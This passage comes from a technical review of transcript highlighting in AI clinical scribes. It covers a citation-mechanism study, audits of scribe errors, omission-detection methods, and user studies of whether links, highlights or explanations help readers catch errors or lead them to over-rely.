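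van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used this method to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, decides whether to add a citation. They asked short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and supplied one document each time. The relevant document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the irrelevant one was a factual sentence of the same form about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

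After the answer, the model could write either an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or a full stop. The researchers measured the difference $D$ between the model's scores for these two symbols. They then calculated how much of the gap between the runs each patch closed:

$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If $D$ were 3 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raised it from −2 to 1 would score 0.6, because it would have restored 60% of the difference.

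The patches pointed to the following sequence:

1. In the earliest layer, the model adds information to the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document.
2. When "Uganda" appears again in the question, the activation there reflects the match. The question was identical in both runs, but changing this activation alone was enough to restore or break the citation.
3. Many parts of the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one attention head removed over 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.
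4. Late layers raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

Van Dort and Heuss expected that if the model cited the document because it had used that document to find the answer, the activation at the answer would be crucial. That activation was not among the most decisive. They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, in a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

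Changing the strength of the identified parts of the model confirmed that they affect citation. Multiplying their strength by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening a stricter selection of parts to 0.6 of normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The answers changed little, which fits the idea that citing is partly separate from answering.

The evidence for name matching has a weakness. The researchers describe the irrelevant documents as being about a different subject, so the two runs differed in both the name and the fact. A document saying that Uganda exports coffee would be a harder test because it would match the name without containing the answer.

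The study also doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answer, so "Kampala" may well have come from the document even if the citation depended on the name. They acknowledge this limit and note that patching shows which parts matter but not how information travels between them.

### From short questions to clinical notes

None of these experiments used a clinical conversation, and the patching study is especially unlike a scribe's work. It covered one small model and short factual questions, and mainly tested whether the model would cite a single document. A scribe has to decide which of perhaps hundreds of lines to cite. Several may mention the same drug, so matching the name would not be enough to choose between them. For N2, matching "lisinopril" would lead to T3 and miss T4, which contains the date and the cough.

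When van Dort and Heuss tried their adjustment on questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The parts they identified evidently explain little about how the model chooses among sources.

Their results also apply only to self-citation, since patching the writing model would reveal nothing about a post-hoc search. Wallat and colleagues call post-hoc citations unfaithful by design, but a post-hoc search may still find a line the model used, and probably would for N4, which has only one obvious source.

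A deletion test can check highlights however they were produced, because it needs only the highlighted lines and the model that wrote the note. Only the scribe's maker is likely to have the probabilities that ContextCite requires, but an outside researcher could delete the highlighted lines, have the scribe write the note again, and check whether the statement still appears. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes such a test, in which another language model judges whether the new text still implies the original sentence. It reports that removing the selected sentences has a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from memory. If the scribe accepts only recordings, the researcher would have to edit the audio.

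Testing a freely available model would not safely replace testing the scribe's own. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how different models responded to the same deletions in yes-or-no questions. Every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement score was 0.451 when the researchers deleted sentences and 0.168 when they deleted single words.

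Replacing a fact may be more informative than deleting it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. A researcher could change "penicillin" to "codeine" in T2 and leave T8 alone. If the new note listed codeine, the drug name would have come from T2. If it still listed penicillin, T8 would be the more likely source, though the model could also have detected the contradiction and resolved it in favor of the doctor's version. Changing the drug to codeine only in T8 would help distinguish these two possibilities.

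## Audits of scribe products: which errors a highlight exposes

The value of a highlight also depends on which mistakes AI scribes make. A feature that exposes every wrong dose would be little help to a doctor whose scribe mostly leaves things out. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the errors of three commercial scribes, identified only as A, B and C.

### The errors of three commercial scribes

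The three products wrote notes for the same 142 consultations. In 57 of them, British clinicians spoke with actors playing patients. Another 45 came from ACI-Bench, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. Scribes B and C heard replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcripts and wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565. The products wrote all the notes for the study, not in live care, and had no patient records.

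Language models did most of the auditing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error in each of eleven passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each one separately, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 177 notes (31.3%). Different passes often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

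These were the six largest groups:

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | 33 | The patient answered the allergy question, but the note has no allergy status |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man who gave his name as John Smith became a woman |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice |
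| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a calendar date |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation has examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note has a heart tracing that reception had yet to arrange |

The study's design probably inflated the error counts in two of these groups. In a hospital, a scribe connected to the health record would usually have the patient's name and sex, and could correctly turn "yesterday" into a date. Leaving out both groups lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

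Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. A physician co-author upheld 20 of the 21 accepted candidates in one sample, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld all 12 in the other. They also judged all 13 candidates that the models had rejected to be genuine errors, so the models had applied a stricter standard than the clinicians. But the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, and may have been inclined to accept anything presented as a possible error.

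Fox, the lead author, lists an address at Composo, where the study took place. The authors build commercial tools for evaluating AI systems, and a high error rate in scribes is good for that business. They published their findings and prompts, so others can repeat the audit on any scribe they have access to. However, they withheld the notes and the product names, so no one can check the figures for a particular scribe.

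### How the review changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the reviewer's instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence, but told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of candidates it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates would therefore need to know how each vendor decided what to count as an error.

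The same problem affects comparisons of how often scribes omit information. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in this study, a far smaller share than in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues discuss, led by Biro, Anderson and Kernberg.

| Audit | Source of the notes | Reviewers | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | Junior doctors who had read the scripted visits aloud | 54% and 83% |
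| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | People using a scoring guide for each case | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, given transcripts | Two clinical experts with a list of required elements | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | Language models | 23.1% |

Audits count omissions differently, so the low figure doesn't mean that the three newer scribes left out less. A reviewer with a list of required elements can count every missing one, while the models in the newer study could reject an omission as clinically unimportant. They accepted 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% from the search for fabrications. They also treated a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, which explained 10 of 40 rejected omissions in a sample. Another audit might count an allergy as missing if it appeared only in the middle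 of the history.

But strict reviewing cannot explain the whole difference. Omissions made up about 31% of the candidates in the sample of 115 notes, so even accepting every candidate would have given an omission share well below 54%. Much of the gap must have arisen earlier, from how the models searched for errors or from the choice of products and consultations. The two products in Biro's study were 29 percentage points apart even with the same reviewers.

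An error type's share of the total also depends on how many other errors a study finds. Invented names, for example, reduce the share of errors that are omissions, even if omissions are just as common. Counting the notes that contain omissions avoids this problem. In the newer study, 15.4% of notes had at least one accepted omission. This is close to the 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes, but the methods differed so much that the agreement could be a coincidence.

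### What a highlight would show for each kind of error

Fox and colleagues did not test transcript highlights, so what a highlight would have shown for the errors they found can only be inferred from how the software picks passages.

Fabrications seem the easiest errors to expose, because the transcript contains no source for them. But software that always returns the nearest match could still highlight T7 as the source for N5, and a doctor who noticed only the shared word "chest" could mistake a contradiction for confirmation.

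Some of the invented examinations would be harder to catch. In one telephone consultation, the clinician explained that they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. If the patient had described the rash, the highlighted words would match the note well, but the note would be wrong to present the patient's account as the clinician's observation. The speaker label would reveal this error if the software had labelled the speaker correctly.

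In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B listed an aspirin allergy in the note. That could lead doctors to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack. A highlight would probably mark the doctor's question, and the reader would find no clear answer after it. But if the speech recogniser had filled the gap with a guess, the transcript would appear to confirm the allergy, and the doctor would have to play the audio to learn that the answer was inaudible.

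When the note gets a detail wrong, the correct version is usually in the transcript, so a highlight should expose the error. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. Scribe B's note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. A highlight on the doctor's whole instruction would expose the error to anyone who compared the numbers. A narrower highlight on only "500 mg" and "four times a day" would hide it, because it would leave out "two", the word missing from the note.

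Other details differ so much from the source that the search might fail. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. A word search for "nifedipine" would find nothing, which should make the doctor suspicious. A search by meaning might find the remark about painkillers for cramps, where she could read the right name. Either result would help her more than a highlight on an unrelated remark about blood pressure.

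Highlights help much less when a note puts accurate text in the wrong place. The audit found 46 cases of irrelevant or misplaced text. If a scribe moves a symptom from the patient's history to the examination findings, the highlight can match every word without drawing attention to the heading.

A retracted treatment is a particularly awkward case because the transcript contains words that closely match the error in the note. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately corrected the proposal by saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note had "Thumb spica applied". A highlight on the proposal alone would seem to support the note. The highlight might even be faithful to how the model produced the line, if the model had used the proposal and ignored the correction.

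Showing a few lines on either side of the highlight would have exposed this error, because the correction came immediately. To catch a correction made much later in the visit, the software would have to search for other remarks about the same treatment, especially ones that cancel it. All 11 findings about retracted treatment came from this one consultation and represent about two distinct errors, so the audit does not show how common the problem is.

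Transcript highlights also fail to expose speech-recognition errors, because the highlighted passage contains the same mistake as the note. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe their experience with Epic's own scribe at a hospital in Amsterdam. The scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". The first error is odd enough for a doctor to notice, but the second could pass for something the patient said, and the highlighted text would match the note. A doctor could confirm the error only from the audio, which the hospital's system deletes after a week.

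Transcription errors may also explain some of the wrong details in the audit. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Fox and colleagues compared the notes with reference transcripts of the consultations. A highlight would expose the error if Scribe C's own transcript had "Cetraben", but would hide it if that transcript already had "cetirizine".

Readers can see a change in certainty, such as "Let's try" becoming "Start" in N4, if the highlight includes the whole phrase. In 46 of the audit's findings, the scribe recorded a plan as completed or an option as a decision. In one case, a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. Highlighting either drug name alone would make the note look correct, but highlighting the whole sentence would show that the patient was to take only one.

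Clinicians adjust the certainty of AI drafts. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 pairs of note sections from AI drafts and final notes at the University of California. In text they reworded, clinicians added expressions of uncertainty to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such expressions from 3,135. The most common change was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

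This doesn't prove that the drafts overstated what the doctors had said, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare them with the transcripts. A doctor who adds "possibly" may be correcting the scribe or recording a doubt she never voiced. In the second case, the draft could match the highlighted transcript perfectly and still be more certain than the doctor was.

An omission has no text in the note to select, but the doctor might find one by luck while checking something else. Selecting N2 would take her to T4, and the dizziness is in the next line. Similarly, selecting the advice might have led to a passage that also contained the missing gastroenteritis diagnosis. But she wouldn't see a remark made far from any passage the note links to.

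Fox and colleagues suggest a check that does not depend on links. Before signing, a doctor can look in the note for the diagnosis she gave the patient. This check works for the main points of a visit, but less well for a remark she has already forgotten.

### Correct statements that nobody spoke aloud

A statement with no highlight may still be correct. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied 45 rehabilitation sessions and the therapists' own notes. The researchers divided the notes into 862 claims and had five language models judge whether the transcripts supported each one. Most of the models found no support for 475 of the claims (55%).

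The unsupported claims covered things a therapist sees or measures, such as how a patient walks and how much help he needs. The exact share is uncertain because all five models agreed on only 225 of the 475. Rehabilitation is also an extreme case. The visits in ACI-Bench are closer to ordinary consultations, and Hossain and colleagues note that far more of the content in its notes comes from speech.

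If a therapist adds an observation to a draft that nobody said aloud, a transcript search will either find nothing or return something misleading. For a note that a patient needed one person's help to stand, the search might highlight "Ready to stand up?", which refers to the same event but doesn't indicate how much help he needed.

Information from the health record causes the same difficulty. Meijer and de Jong explain that a scribe with access to the record can connect the spoken word "diuretic" with a prescription for furosemide 20 mg once daily. A highlight on "diuretic" would show why the note mentions the drug, but the name and dose come from the prescription. The doctor would need a separate link to the record to check them.

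If a note links only to the transcript, a correct dose from the patient's record and an invented dose could look alike, since neither would have a matching passage. The software could at least label text by origin, so that the doctor knows whether to check the record, rely on her own observation or suspect a fabrication.

A true statement can still lack a proper source. Suppose N5 came from an in-person visit where the doctor listened to the patient's chest in silence and found it clear. The line would be correct, but nothing in the recording would support it. The doctor could approve it from memory, but a colleague who read the note later could not tell that the software had produced the finding without evidence.

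### Highlighting what the note left out

To expose omissions, the software has to start from the transcript rather than the note and mark what the note is missing. This is sometimes hard because many automated checkers are poor at detecting omissions.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, tested this with pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other was missing a fact or had added or altered text. A language model judge read the transcript and scored each note separately. The researchers calculated how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

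Results for the eight versions of the judge ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered text but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. In practice, a judge also has to assess a note without a complete version for comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 10% or less, the best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a warning was almost no evidence of an omission. A judge from the Gemini family did somewhat better on single notes but was still much worse at finding omissions than additions.

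Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" is difficult because it gives the model nothing definite to check. They suggest listing the facts in the transcript first, then looking for each one in the note. For the invented consultation, the list would include "dizzy on standing", and the software could check whether the draft contains it.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
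|---|---|---|
| List the facts, then check each one in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that asks the model to do both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods therefore missed most of the notes with an omission. They also failed when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. The same team designed the test and the remedies, and chose the cut-offs for flagging after seeing results. When the researchers applied the methods to notes from the three commercial scribes, the cut-offs no longer worked and needed adjusting.

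Listing the facts first also helps with highlighting, because the software can keep track of where each fact came from. Hossain and colleagues listed the medical concepts in each transcript with the lines that mentioned them. Their software compared this list with a draft note and gave a language model each missing concept with up to two supporting lines. For the invented consultation, it would pair "dizziness" with T5.

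The model then added the missing information to the note, which risked introducing unsupported claims. In the rehabilitation sessions, it added 4,703 claims, and a language model found support in the transcript for 75% of them. Some of the others may have been fabrications, and the checking model may have missed the evidence for the rest. Showing the doctor T5 and letting her decide whether to add the dizziness would avoid putting unsupported text in the note.

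Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that shows omissions in this way. It flags source sentences in blue if they seem important and missing from the summary, and flags summary sentences in red if they seem unsupported. The blue flags could be called reverse highlighting, since they lead the reader to content that the summary lacks.

To place the blue flags, a language model rates each source sentence five times for importance and for how well the summary covers it. The software averages the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags a sentence if

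$$\text{importance}\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\text{coverage}\ge\gamma$$

where $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are two cut-offs. With both set at 0.5, the invented transcript might give these results:

| Line | Importance | 1 − coverage | Blue flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2, penicillin and rash | 1.0 | 0.0 | No |
| T5, dizziness on standing | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| T7, no chest examination | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |

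Lowering $\tau$ to 0.4 would also flag T7, which would help the doctor catch N5. In a long visit, however, the same change could flag many trivial remarks.

Bedi and colleagues choose the two cut-offs using documents in which GPT-5 has labelled the important omissions. Starting with the pairs of cut-offs that flag the most text, they test which pairs leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average, with 95% confidence. From the pairs that pass, they choose the one that flags the fewest sentences. They have to test the two cut-offs together because adding a coverage cut-off afterwards could remove flags from real omissions.

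The guarantee applies to the average across similar documents, so a particular note may still have an important omission without a flag. It also depends on GPT-5's labels. For ACI-Bench, GPT-5 judged importance partly from the human-written notes. Fox and colleagues checked 45 of these notes and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, about seven per note on average. If the human writer had left out the dizziness, GPT-5 might have labelled it unimportant.

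On ACI-Bench, the system found 88.7% of the labelled omissions by flagging 29.3% of the sentences in the conversation, or about 15 per visit. GPT-5 had labelled roughly a third of those flagged sentences as omissions. The detection rate is much higher than in the companion paper, but there are also far more false alarms, and the two studies counted different things. For long hospital records, the system flagged 62% to 66% of the source text, so it would save a doctor little time over rereading everything.

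In a preliminary test of 75 reviews, clinicians caught 50.4% of the omissions without the system's flags and 60.3% with them, with no increase in review time. Coverage with the flags was 79.0%, but this figure appears to include omissions that the system flagged and the clinician did not report. The rise of about ten percentage points in the clinicians' own detection is therefore a better measure of how much the flags helped them.

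## Readers: what highlights help people catch, and what they make them miss

Bedi and colleagues tested their omission flags with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and the improvement in the clinicians' own detection was not statistically significant. Larger experiments have measured how links and highlights affect people who check a machine's text, and the results seem to conflict. In one, links helped readers find errors that most of them otherwise missed. In another, highlights led readers to accept more wrong answers, an effect researchers call over-reliance. None of these larger experiments tested clinicians reviewing notes from an AI scribe.

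### Links that led readers to the error

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested Traceable Text on 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council. The participants read doctors' notes alongside GPT-4 summaries and answered questions about them. Each person had links between the two texts for only half of the questions.

The summaries for the first four questions contained real GPT-4 errors. Some errors contradicted the doctor's note, and others added claims missing from it. To answer correctly, a reader had to notice and resolve the disagreement. Each question had five options, and the reader had to select all the correct ones and no others, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time. For the other four questions, experts had checked the summaries and links beforehand, and the readers knew this.

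| Summaries | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Checked by experts | 75% | 90% |

One person did not finish, so each percentage covers 40 answers from 20 readers. With links, the number of correct answers about the flawed summaries rose from 5 to 28. The smaller gain for the checked summaries, from 30 to 36, could be due to chance. Links also cut the average time readers took to answer a question about a flawed summary from 2.9 minutes to 1.8.

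The links were post hoc. They helped because they took readers to a good passage to check, whether or not GPT-4 had used it.

Readers without links got seven out of eight questions about flawed summaries wrong, yet they were about as confident in their answers as readers with links. Clinicians have to open the highlights themselves, and a doctor who feels sure of a line has little reason to select it, even though her confidence may be a poor guide to whether she should.

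The experiment probably overstates how much links would help with a draft note. Each question directed the reader to a part of the summary with an error, whereas a doctor has to decide which lines to check. Errors were also unusually common in the experiment. By comparison, medical residents who reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries of medical notes found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three. Some links are also wrong (12 of 159 in the expert check), and Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate a claim's accuracy.

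### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found in *HoT* that highlights can also hide errors. Their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, has a language model repeat a question with the key facts marked, then mark the same facts where it uses them in a step-by-step answer. The reader sees the marks as coloured highlights.

The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers and had at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw every answer with highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

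| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights worked faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they also accepted far more of the wrong ones. This would be expected if highlights simply made people more likely to accept any answer. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points, so if the two groups were about the same size, chance could easily explain the 5.7-point gain on correct answers. Chance is less likely to explain the 17.4-point loss on wrong answers.

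Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on real sets of questions, where models are usually right. Their averages imply that the benefit disappears once about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy counts missing an error the same as doubting a correct answer, so it is a poor measure for clinical notes.

Suppose clinicians reviewed 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong, and behaved exactly like these students:

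| Mistake by the reviewer | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong statement | 14 | 23 |
| Rejects a correct statement | 201 | 147 |
| Total | 215 | 170 |

Highlights would reduce the total number of mistakes readers make, but nine more errors would get into the notes. A doctor who needlessly doubts a correct statement may spend a few seconds checking the transcript, while a wrong dose or allergy could harm the patient.

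The kind of error probably contributed to the result. Nguyen and colleagues attribute a model's arithmetic errors mainly to faulty calculation or invalid inference, so a wrong answer can use all the right numbers. The highlights then correctly match the numbers to the question but don't show the faulty step. Highlights on T3 and T4 likewise wouldn't show that "because of" in N2 is unsupported.

### Showing the source or explaining it

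*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of support for the same answers. The researchers recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform and had them check answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had also told the model to write plausible but incorrect ones.

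One group of 54 people could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a BM25 word search ranked most relevant to the answer, and the last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer. Neither of these two groups could open the article.

| Support | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Correct answers accepted (estimate) |
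|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers shown to each group were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and they don't reflect the large difference in over-reliance. Irons and colleagues confirm that people with explanations did significantly worse on the wrong answers than either other group.

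The explanations were partly designed to persuade. The prompt told the model to justify the answer, although the model argued against some wrong answers instead. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check.

All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements and trusted the support they saw to a similar degree. But the group given explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given the paragraphs. A persuasive explanation from one model may therefore make another model look more reliable.

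People who saw the paragraphs accepted fewer than 70% of the answers, so they must also have rejected some correct ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it. A doctor who selected N2 and saw only T4 might do the same, because the drug's name is in T3.

The choice of support mattered more when answers were more complex. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They also scored higher than people given paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. For short answers such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

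Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast among 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

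These results suggest that an AI scribe should show the doctor the conversation rather than have another model tell her that the line is fine. If the software justified N3 by stating that the patient had a cough from an ACE inhibitor, it would only repeat the inference she needs to check. She could see from T3 and T4 that nobody in the conversation had made that connection.

### Why the results differ

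The experiments differed in several ways at once, so no single comparison explains their results.

| Feature | Kambhamettu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Irons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Mostly members of a patient council | Students | Adults recruited online |
| Task | Answer questions about a medical note | Judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions | Judge facts extracted from news articles |
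| What was wrong | Real errors by GPT-4 | Real errors by several models | Errors written on request |
| Share wrong | All summaries in the first part, none in the second | Half of the answers | 30% of the answers |
| Time limit | None reported | Two minutes per answer | None reported |

The most convincing explanation is that the studies differed in whether the text readers saw could expose the error. A link in Traceable Text could take the reader to a sentence that contradicted the summary. In the arithmetic problems, the highlighted facts were often true, and the mistake was in how the model combined them. In the third experiment, the paragraphs contained the article's own words, while the explanations often contained an argument for the wrong answer.

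If this is right, the same transcript highlight could help with one line of a note and mislead with another. It should help when the note has the wrong dose and the transcript has the right one, but less so when the note joins two true remarks in a way nobody intended.

The wrong answers in the news experiment were also fairly easy to refute with the source. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and another replaced camera traps with drones. A scribe's error may be much smaller, such as a missing "two" in a paracetamol dose, and a reader who sees that most of the words match may stop checking.

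Time pressure may have made the students more willing to trust the highlights. Participants in the Traceable Text study spent an average of 2.9 minutes on each flawed summary without links, so a two-minute limit like the students' would have stopped many of them before they finished. Doctors with patients waiting are also under time pressure, even without a fixed limit. But none of the researchers tested the same task with and without a limit, so its effect is unknown.

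The share of wrong answers could matter in a similar way. People who keep finding errors have a reason to stay suspicious, but a doctor who has checked dozens of correct lines may begin to skim. The experiments had far more errors than most drafts would, so clinicians may read real drafts less carefully than the participants read theirs. Testing this would require giving each clinician many notes with only a few errors among them.

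### Whether expertise protects the reader

Physicians can still accept wrong AI answers that come with citations, though their training should help them notice when a passage doesn't support a statement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians received a language model's answers with citations and could revise their own decisions. They were less likely to resist a wrong recommendation if they thought its citations supported it.

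The physicians judged well when they decided that the evidence was poor, but they did not reliably notice when a source was about the right disease or drug and lacked the specific evidence that would make the answer correct. A highlight on T3 for N2 would be such a source, because the doctor's question names the right drug but not the date or the cough.

Those physicians were deciding a medical question, whereas a clinician with a draft note is checking a record of her own visit. She knows N5 is false because she remembers that the consultation was by telephone. Her memory helps less with the dizziness, which the patient mentioned once, and a colleague who wasn't on the call can't rely on memory at all.

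If the draft contains a finding she expected, she may also misremember the visit as the note describes it. A transcript highlight might correct her, but only if she selects the line.

### What clinicians do with links

The news experiment excluded a participant's answers about an article if that person had hardly used the support. In practice, a clinician can sign a note without opening any highlights. No scribe maker appears to have published logs of how clinicians use its highlights, so how often this happens is unknown.

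The nearest available count comes from a different kind of software. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* describes physicians who reviewed the charts of complex patients with a tool that linked to the underlying clinical notes. They opened 252 links in 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average for each patient case ranged from 0.9 to 5.8. Link counts don't show how much the physicians checked, because the physicians also spent much of their time reading the notes directly.

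Clinicians seem to like links when they try them. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) tested these links with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians, who read AI summaries of invented patient records and could click any sentence to see a matching sentence in the source. They gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and one said the links made it "much easier to trust the summary".

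The researchers did not measure whether the links helped anyone find an error, so we don't know whether the extra trust was justified. Hartman works at Abstractive Health, a company that would benefit from a good usability result. The software showed only one source sentence for each summary sentence, even if the summary sentence combined several. Participants said one location was enough, but for N2 a single source sentence would leave out either the drug's name or the patient's reason for stopping it.

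Participants also said they liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected. This is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that look normal. Readers would probably click on an unexpected aspirin allergy, but if they were busy they might pass over a line as common as "Chest clear on auscultation" or a plausible cause for a cough.

Research on AI scribes in use has mostly measured the time and burden of documentation. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainees should use AI scribes, points out that safe use depends on clinicians being able to review a note and actually doing so, and that the published evidence establishes neither.

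*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes over two months and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. The researchers also looked at the vendor's figure for how much text physicians edited. The ratings can include only errors that physicians noticed. The amount of editing is no better a measure of detection, because a physician may rewrite a correct sentence for style and leave a wrong one alone.

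A direct test would give clinicians draft notes from their own recent visits, with known errors in the drafts, show highlights to only some of the clinicians, and count the errors left in the signed notes. Some highlights should be incomplete or misleading, because a test with only perfect highlights could not show whether bad ones cause over-reliance.

### Using a highlight to recover a forgotten detail

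One physician's account suggests a use that the experiments did not cover. In Mayo Clinic's *Impact of artificial intelligence-based clinical documentation tools on clinical workflow* (2025), Paul Scholten, a specialist in physical medicine and rehabilitation, says his AI scribe lets him see the transcript and the "linked evidence" for parts of the summary. He finds this helpful when the summary has a gap and he can't remember the details he discussed with the patient.

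Scholten describes using highlights to find information missing from the note, whereas makers mostly present them as a way to verify what the note already contains. His approach can work because related remarks are often close together, as the cough and the dizziness are in the invented consultation. But the doctor would first have to notice that something was missing.

Scholten says he is concerned that his scribe sometimes leaves out social history and details of the patient's home. Both matter in rehabilitation, where a doctor may need to know whether a patient has stairs at home. He therefore considers it important to review the note.

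His description also shows how easily a reader can take a highlight as a claim about where the summary's text came from. He calls linked evidence the evidence "that was used to produce a specific portion of the summary". This may be true of his scribe, but he cannot confirm it from the display alone, and the links can help him find a forgotten detail either way. His account is one satisfied user's report on his employer's website, and it gives no figures for how often he opens the links or what he finds.

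### Why checking may not save time

Readers worked faster with the links in Traceable Text, the highlights in the student experiment and the retrieved paragraphs, but a doctor who feels obliged to check the whole draft may save little time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. The software showed charts of the patient's data beside the text so that physicians could check each section on the spot.

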